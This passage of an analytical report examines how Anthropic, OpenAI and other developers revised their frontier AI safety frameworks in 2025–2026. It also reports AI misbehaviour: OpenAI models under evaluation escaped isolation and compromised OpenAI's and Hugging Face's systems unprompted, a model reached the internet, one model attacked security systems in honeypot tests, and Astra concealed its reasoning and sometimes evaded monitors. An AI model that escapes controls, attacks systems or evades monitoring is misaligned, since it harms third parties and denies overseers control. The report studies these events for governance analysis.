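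Anthropic's reasoning depended on how the harm would happen. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request) was a more likely cause than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

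The claim about weapons is the weak point, because an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic might answer that this is very unlikely, but it cited no new finding about insiders, and it had already reviewed which attackers the standard covered when it wrote version 2.0 seven months earlier.

The timing may be innocent, since people are most likely to notice mistakes in a requirement when they are about to have to meet it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the company's security already met the old standard on 14 May, and Anthropic's changelog entry does not include this information. In either case, Anthropic narrowed the scope of a commitment, no review date was involved, and the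 coming launch most likely prompted the change.

The launch should also have triggered a review, because Anthropic had promised in version 2.1 to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards, as it did with ASL-3. This event trigger did not require Anthropic to publish the review, and the policy page has no entry between 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026, so readers of the page cannot tell whether the review took place.

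### Removing the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic divided this commitment into two lists. One contains what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

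Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if the careful ones stop and the careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The careful ones could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an unnamed executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

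Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the release. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. He wrote that it was not a response to current AI systems having become catastrophically dangerous, because he did not believe they had, or to the realisation that adequate regulation was unlikely, which was not very recent. He welcomed the end of some old requirements that he felt had been distorting the company's safety work.

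By this account, the rewrite drew partly on experience of a requirement distorting safety work, which is evidence about a safeguard. The removal of the pause is harder to explain as a response to new evidence, because it rests mainly on an argument about competitors that was already available in 2023. Karnofsky's own list of what did not prompt the change includes the most obvious kinds of new evidence. There was also no scheduled review date that could have prompted it.

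In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even if Anthropic keeps every promise in the policy, it has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument that a model is safe enough, then judges that argument itself. Mowshowitz sympathises with the difficulty of naming every red line in advance but considers it a bad sign if a developer cannot name any.

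Karnofsky replies that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

This is correct about what the document allowed, but it underestimates the promise's effect. A company that has publicly promised to pause has to withdraw the promise publicly before it can carry on, and Anthropic did have to publish a rewrite, explain it at length and take the criticism. Under the new version, Anthropic could carry on in the same situation without withdrawing anything. It would have to explain in a risk report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and, if the case depends heavily on competitors being at least as dangerous, get approval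 from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The rewritten policy keeps some promises to delay in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case it gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

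GovAI points out that frameworks of this type have been a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. A company that weakens its framework may therefore lead legislators to accept weaker practices as normal.

### Risk reports every three to six months

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of scheduled review. The first is a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report must cover the evidence on what Anthropic's models can do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk from each threat, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also explain any notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

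The first report appeared in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the second to 14 August, 171 days after the reporting duty took effect on 24 February and ten days before the six-month limit. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

The second report corrected the first. For eleven months, Anthropic had failed to notice that the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers were running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The report also describes a separate incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw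 to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable.

The rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings also rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models attributes this to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had become less confident in that rating because models were reaching the top of its best task-based tests.

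These two rating changes are the clearest signs in the policy's history of a scheduled review following the evidence. Anthropic made both because of something it had learned, and both went in the direction the evidence supported. The schedule probably helped, because having to look back at the last report makes it awkward to leave a known error uncorrected. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, since Anthropic was disclosing a lot that it did not have to. But only the ratings changed, and no commitment depends on whether a risk is "very low" or "low".

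Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy. According to the contents list, it covers the new thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, the coverage dates, the rules on redactions, and changes to governance and review. These headings cover most of what changed from version 3.1 to version 3.4. The statement in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause has no heading of its own, and neither do the refined rules in version 3.3 on when a single model needs an extra analysis between reports.

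Since 8 July 2026, a report has only had to describe the company as it was on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this lets its staff write a more thorough report without having to include last-minute developments. The August report describes the models as of 15 July, so it used the full 30 days. This is a reasonable trade for a 186-page document, but it can make the evidence up to a month older.

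Anthropic has also promised to have an outside party check, roughly once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers only compliance, so the reviewer does not have to consider whether the policy's thresholds are still appropriate.

### A roadmap of dated goals

The second scheduled review is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most with a target date. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will openly grade itself against them. It hopes the dates will act as a "forcing function" for work that needs several departments to cooperate and would otherwise be neglected in favor of commercial priorities.

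Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old goals with their original dates, which makes the record easy to check:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start long-shot security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way, reported on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Set a follow-up goal on data retention or announce that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | Announced on 5 May that there would be none |
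| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly" achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that shows which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's constitution, the document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; goal retired on 19 October |
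| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters can | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met most of the dates or missed them by days. Ten days before the security study was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It explained in its log that it had moved the staff to a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

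Anthropic gave figures for the early finish. It built an automated system to attack the filters on its models and compared it with the best human submissions to its bug bounties, using eight questions against each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

The retired goal had two parts, and it shows why it matters what happens to each part of a commitment. The first part was to check a sample of Anthropic's training data for conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic did this, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing, so evidence supports weakening this part of the commitment. The second part was to test Anthropic's arguments about alignment thoroughly, which Anthropic admits it did less extensively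 than it had intended. Retiring the goal dropped this part too, although it had not yet served its purpose.

Anthropic alone judges whether it met these goals. It has promised to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it, but outsiders have little evidence beyond its explanation.

The text around a dated list can also be left out of date. Anthropic revised the roadmap on 19 October, but the section on current capabilities is still dated 22 February. The risk of catastrophic sabotage is still rated "very low" there, although the August report had raised the rating to "low". The old description of the novel-weapons threshold also remains, five months after version 3.3 replaced it.

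### The biological weapons threshold

The February threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapon had to be capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The team must be able to use the model for the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

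Neither threshold is clearly stricter. The new one is tighter in that a smaller catastrophe now counts. It is looser in that the model must be able to replace an expert, whereas previously it only had to help significantly. Under Zhu's convention, a change in both directions counts as a weakening.

Anthropic said in the changelog that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". This reason concerns how an attack might happen, and the entry cites no test result. In September, Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the revised threshold "for functionally replacing rare expert talent". It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model. An outsider would need the test results to tell whether Mythos 5.1 would also have fallen short of the February threshold.

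### The AI research threshold

No part of the policy has changed more often than the threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.0 introduced it, version 2.1 split it in two, version 3.0 replaced it, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 reworded it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic warned that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company wanted.

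A model meets the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

In version 3.0, Anthropic had described this doubling as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified progress, which is the harder condition to meet because researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make progress twice as fast. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means making two years of gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On its policy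 page, Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

Under version 3.4, progress meets the threshold only if its pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. The second condition excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if the easy discoveries had run out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, AI could double the speed of research just by restoring the old pace. Anthropic decided that this does not count because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might just continue.

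Both revisions made the threshold harder to cross, or at least ruled out the easier readings of it. Anthropic made them for conceptual reasons, after readers found an ambiguity and colleagues raised a difficult case. That is a respectable way to improve a definition, but it is uncomfortable for a company to narrow a threshold when its own measurements are very close to it and still approaching. The August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the unredacted version, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had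 not been crossed.

METR's review came out on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the date the report describes. By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and much of the story played out in its filings for investors. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
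- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to do so in the past.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by how fast it was progressing overall and by the models it expected to build, not by the ones it already had.

The day before the last of these, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR had also tested the model and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These statements are compatible with the filing because they are about one model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast is enough.

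Counting forecasts as evidence is sensible because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will decide too late. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic had said its September model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The disadvantage of relying on forecasts is that outsiders cannot check ones they have not seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. He found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

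An event trigger prompted this decision, not a scheduled review. The evidence changed after the August risk report and before the next one was due in February. The decision went in the direction METR's figures supported.

Anthropic declared the threshold met before the safeguards were ready. In the roadmap, it had thought that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027" and had expected to finish most of its safety goals by then. One goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, is comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development to catch misconduct by employees or AI systems. The declaration came 52 days before that date.

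It is also unclear which duties the decision triggered. The promises to delay and the duty to have an outside reviewer examine a heavily redacted report both depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its research as a whole had crossed the threshold but that its newest released model had not. Read literally, the policy might require neither a delay nor an outside review.

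On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months after version 3.0, the company had voluntarily done part of what it no longer promised to do. Karnofsky's side can point to this as proof that a developer may hold back without a binding promise. Mowshowitz's side can reply that Anthropic also chose the terms and can end the pause when it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

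## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta of its framework on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. Unlike Anthropic, it gave itself a deadline for reviewing the document. OpenAI made its main safety changes of 2026 in the summer and autumn rather than at that deadline, after its models had broken into another company's systems and a new model had come close to the framework's highest danger level.

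### Who reviews the framework, and when

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document" but set no date for reviewing it. Instead, a dedicated Preparedness team had to send the company's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group (a panel of staff from across the company) a monthly report on capabilities, misuse and new risks. If any team wanted to change the framework, the report had to include the proposed text and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The advisory group assessed the proposal, the leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision.

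This was a direct attempt to tie revisions to evidence. But the reports were internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone wrote such a summary for version 2, which appeared 16 months later.

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added a promise to "review and potentially update" the document at least once a year. The advisory group still examines proposed changes, but the framework no longer requires monthly reports or a summary of the evidence on both sides. The changelog does not mention either omission.

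The first annual review was due by 15 April 2026. The promise does not oblige OpenAI to publish or change anything, so it may have carried out the review in private, but there is little public sign of it. By September 2026, Zhu had found no labelled version after version 2. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance on 28 May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That could be the conclusion of a review or just a description of how the two documents relate.

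### What changed in version 2

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | New criteria for which risks to track |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical | The lower levels had no practical role |
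| One test for Critical ability in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so in many well-defended critical systems | None given |
| When to test | Continually, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | Frequent launches need tests that scale |
| How to judge safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assess each safeguard directly | The old method was flawed |
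| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority | Continuous attack testing is more durable |

OpenAI also gave four general reasons for the update. Future models would need safeguards that take more planning, launches had become more frequent, more companies were building advanced models, and a year of experience had clarified how to do the work. It reported one relevant test result, that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Otherwise it relied mostly on forecasts and experience, without giving the data behind them. OpenAI credits two competitors for some of its ideas, Anthropic for OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta for part of the criteria for deciding which risks to track.

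The new way of judging safeguards is the change most clearly based on experience, because OpenAI had used the old method and found it inadequate. The removal of persuasion was instead a decision about what the framework is for, and OpenAI cited no finding that its models were less persuasive than it had feared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and decided that persuasion did not fit. It moved the subject to its usage policies and its investigations of misuse.

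In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Among outside readers, ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but complained that OpenAI never stated how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. Mowshowitz (thezvi) warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete.

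One change that tightened the framework became important later. A model able to attack many well-defended systems, but not all software, would have failed the beta's test for finding unknown flaws and would pass the one in version 2. (Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.)

### The competitor clause

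Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

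OpenAI's argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that its own model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model protects few people and still inconveniences legitimate users. OpenAI cited no evidence that a competitor had released such a model or was about to. The lack of evidence is less damaging than it would be for an immediate change, because the clause provides for a future situation, and OpenAI would need evidence before using it.

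The condition about staying ahead of the competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be better than the competitor's. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a careless rival at two, OpenAI could drop to three and still meet this condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Several companies could each decide that their own contribution to the risk was too small to matter, even though their combined contribution was large.

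Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Under version 2, the advisory group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly does not apply to that step.

Zhu counts the clause as an announced weakening because it appears in the changelog. This is generous, since the entry refers to "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous system, and nobody could learn from those words that OpenAI might weaken its safeguards.

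OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its 2026 posts about Astra, the model that reached the Critical level. It added safeguards.

### Footnote 6

Footnote 6, in the section on which models OpenAI must test, covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling an existing one (training a second model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save computing power). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly.

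In the beta, OpenAI promised to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Under the footnote, it has to test only if it already has reason to suspect a change, and testing is the usual way to find such a reason. The footnote's place in the section on testing suggests that "safety measures" includes tests. If the term means only safeguards, the footnote changes little, because a model below High needs no special safeguards anyway.

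None of the twelve changelog entries mentions the footnote, which Zhu classifies as a silent weakening. Goldman and Kahn reported the criticism that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

OpenAI cited no evidence for the footnote. It hardly needed any for quantized models, since storing a model less precisely is unlikely to make it more capable. But OpenAI's own reasons for the update count against exempting fine-tuned models. It wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is a reason to test models that have had only a little extra training. It also wrote that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If so, a result just below the High threshold is a weak basis for exempting everything made from that model.

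The practical argument for the footnote is that a company releasing many small variants cannot run every expensive test on each one. A short automated test for every fine-tuned model would have solved that problem with less risk, and version 2 already provides for such tests. The exemption now matters less for OpenAI's leading models, because it does not apply to models made from one at High or above.

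### The events of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's safety rules changed repeatedly, and the framework's annual deadline had no visible part in it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 7 August | OpenAI's models compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; OpenAI pauses some research work |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has Critical cybersecurity capability, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules |
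| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and promises to develop the framework further |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gains limited internet access |
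| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs |
| 18 November | OpenAI sets out its measures from training to release |

The Hugging Face incident began as a safety test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was evaluating its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target the company.

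Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

Ordinary evaluations of Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, led OpenAI to conclude on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The 2026 changes therefore had two causes, the Hugging Face incident and an event trigger that worked as designed. The trigger was a threshold from 2025, which led OpenAI to act before Astra had harmed anyone.

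OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives both causes. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. The post describes the pause in the past tense, so OpenAI had already carried out the decision when it told the public. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

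OpenAI also described new monitoring rules for research. It had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run and evaluation that used tools. It now required monitoring for all such runs and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

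These rules did not prevent the second pause. In August, OpenAI had added controls to isolate riskier work from the internet, but a month later a research model gained limited access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company then took all frontier training off the live internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

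### New practice, old text

OpenAI made all these changes to its practice, not to the published framework. In August, the company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the whole rulebook, which is more than OpenAI's post had promised. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, it described its measures in another post.

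In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It reached that level with Astra while version 2 was still in force. This was arguably not a broken promise, since "expect" is weaker than "will", but the event trigger did not produce a revision in time.

The missing update left version 2 without a Critical standard for safeguards and security controls, although it describes a High standard in detail. For a model with Critical cybersecurity capability, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls and continued some of the rest. It could argue that it had specified the necessary standard by then and no longer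 had to halt everything. Readers cannot check this against the framework, because the standard was in blog posts that OpenAI wrote while it was deciding what to do with the model.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under the framework. The post gives a good deal of evidence, including test results and the remaining limits on access. But OpenAI chose the standard, applied it and judged the result within 25 days of first suspecting that it needed one.

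Version 2 is now misleading in two ways. It still states that OpenAI has no Critical models. It also omits many of the company's current safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes these safeguards, which include offline training and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. In this respect the company's practice is stricter than its framework, whereas the usual worry about safety policies is that practice will fall short of them.

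Extra safeguards outside the framework are better than none, but they are easier to withdraw because they are not covered by the framework's yearly review or by the rule that the advisory group must examine proposed changes. If OpenAI dropped a measure that it had only described in a post, a comparison of framework versions would not show it. OpenAI can keep a public document current when it chooses to. Its system card for Astra, which reports the model's tests and risks, lists later additions by date, including one from 26 days after the release (OpenAI, 2026).

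### Learning from incidents

Speed is the main argument for revising rules after incidents. OpenAI paused some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident and had new requirements in force within weeks. The drafting lag was close to zero because OpenAI didn't wait for a new version of the framework. A company that waited for its next annual review to apply the same lessons might not have done so until April 2027.

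Incidents also show which control failed. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and built "honeypot" tests, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Few scheduled reviews could produce such a specific test, because before the incident nobody knew to look for this behaviour.

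The same result also shows the limits of the method, because a test built from the last incident is best at detecting a repeat of it. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. Much of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident examines the model's written reasoning, so these safeguards may be less able to catch the next failure.

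Rules made in a hurry can also be too strict. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws. Those limits may be justified for a new and dangerous capability, but someone has to decide later whether they still are. A scheduled review helps because an unnecessary restriction rarely causes an incident that would prompt anyone to reconsider it.

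The more serious objection is that OpenAI knew about this danger before the Hugging Face incident. Version 2 of the framework warned that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating a newly released model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A thorough review in April could have considered both facts and the missing Critical standard. It might not have prevented the incident, but it could have given OpenAI a published standard to apply to Astra four months later.

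Waiting for an incident before revising the rules suits some risks much better than others. The Hugging Face incident was serious, but OpenAI could investigate it, repair the damage and improve its controls. One of the framework's five criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company can still learn from near misses involving such harms, but revising the rules only after the first full-scale incident would be too late.

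## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's annual deadline had no visible effect on its framework, but a shared deadline in February 2025 prompted much of the industry to act at once. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. Google DeepMind already had one, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first in the eight days to 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened.

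### The Paris deadline

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies had to publish the thresholds before the Paris summit.

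Judging by the dates in Zhu's list of framework versions, the deadline seems to have worked. After the start-up Magic published its framework on 2 July 2024, no developer issued a first framework for seven months. Then seven did so in 15 days: Meta (3 February), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February), xAI (10 February), Cohere (11 February) and NVIDIA (17 February). Google DeepMind also released its second version on 4 February, which Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described as "ahead of" the summit. Such different companies are very unlikely to have all found new evidence in the same fortnight, so the deadline is by far the best explanation.

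Unlike a review date in a company's own clause, this date applied to many companies, so anyone could see which of them had missed it, and it coincided with a public event that governments attended. Even so, many signatories published no framework. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* counts 20 organisations that agreed to the commitments, but Zhu found frameworks from only twelve developers. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics signed at Seoul but are not among the twelve.

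The deadline was more reliable at getting frameworks published than at making them substantive. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in 2025 and found a median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. They took their criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%.

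The companies did especially badly on their Seoul promises. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores cover older frameworks as well as the February ones, so they do not isolate the effect of the deadline, but they show that the companies largely failed to set the clear thresholds they had promised.

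xAI's draft is an extreme case. It arrived on the day the summit opened, with a table of thresholds that read "X%", each followed by an example figure. xAI wrote that it would choose the real ones in a future version.

The Seoul commitments also set companies no second deadline, and four of the seven developers that published in those 15 days had not issued a second version by September 2026.

### Promised reviews and actual revisions

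The table lists every labelled version of the four frameworks, with gaps rounded to the nearest month. The Meta and Microsoft entries come from Zhu, who does not quote a review interval from Meta's framework.

| Version | Date | Months since last version | New promise about reviews | Developer's reason for the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | Review "periodically" | First version |
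| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 9 | – | Work with outside experts; experience of using version 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 8 | Update at least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework inadequate | Work with outside experts; lessons from use; changing industry practice |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 7 | Review at least once a year, with the same trigger for going sooner | To spot less extreme risks earlier |
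| xAI, first draft | 10 February 2025 | – | New version within three months | First version |
| xAI, second draft | 20 February 2025 | Under 1 | Same promise repeated | None |
| xAI, final text | 20 August 2025 | 6 | Review "continuously" | None |
| xAI, second final text | 30 December 2025 | 4 | Update before major new capabilities and after incidents | None, but says that it complies with California's law |
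| xAI, third final text | 30 June 2026 | 6 | Review "periodically" | None, but uses the terms of the EU code |
| Meta 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | – | – | First public version |
| Meta 2 | 7 April 2026 | 14 | – | – |
| Microsoft 1 | 8 February 2025 | – | Discuss improvements every six months | First version |
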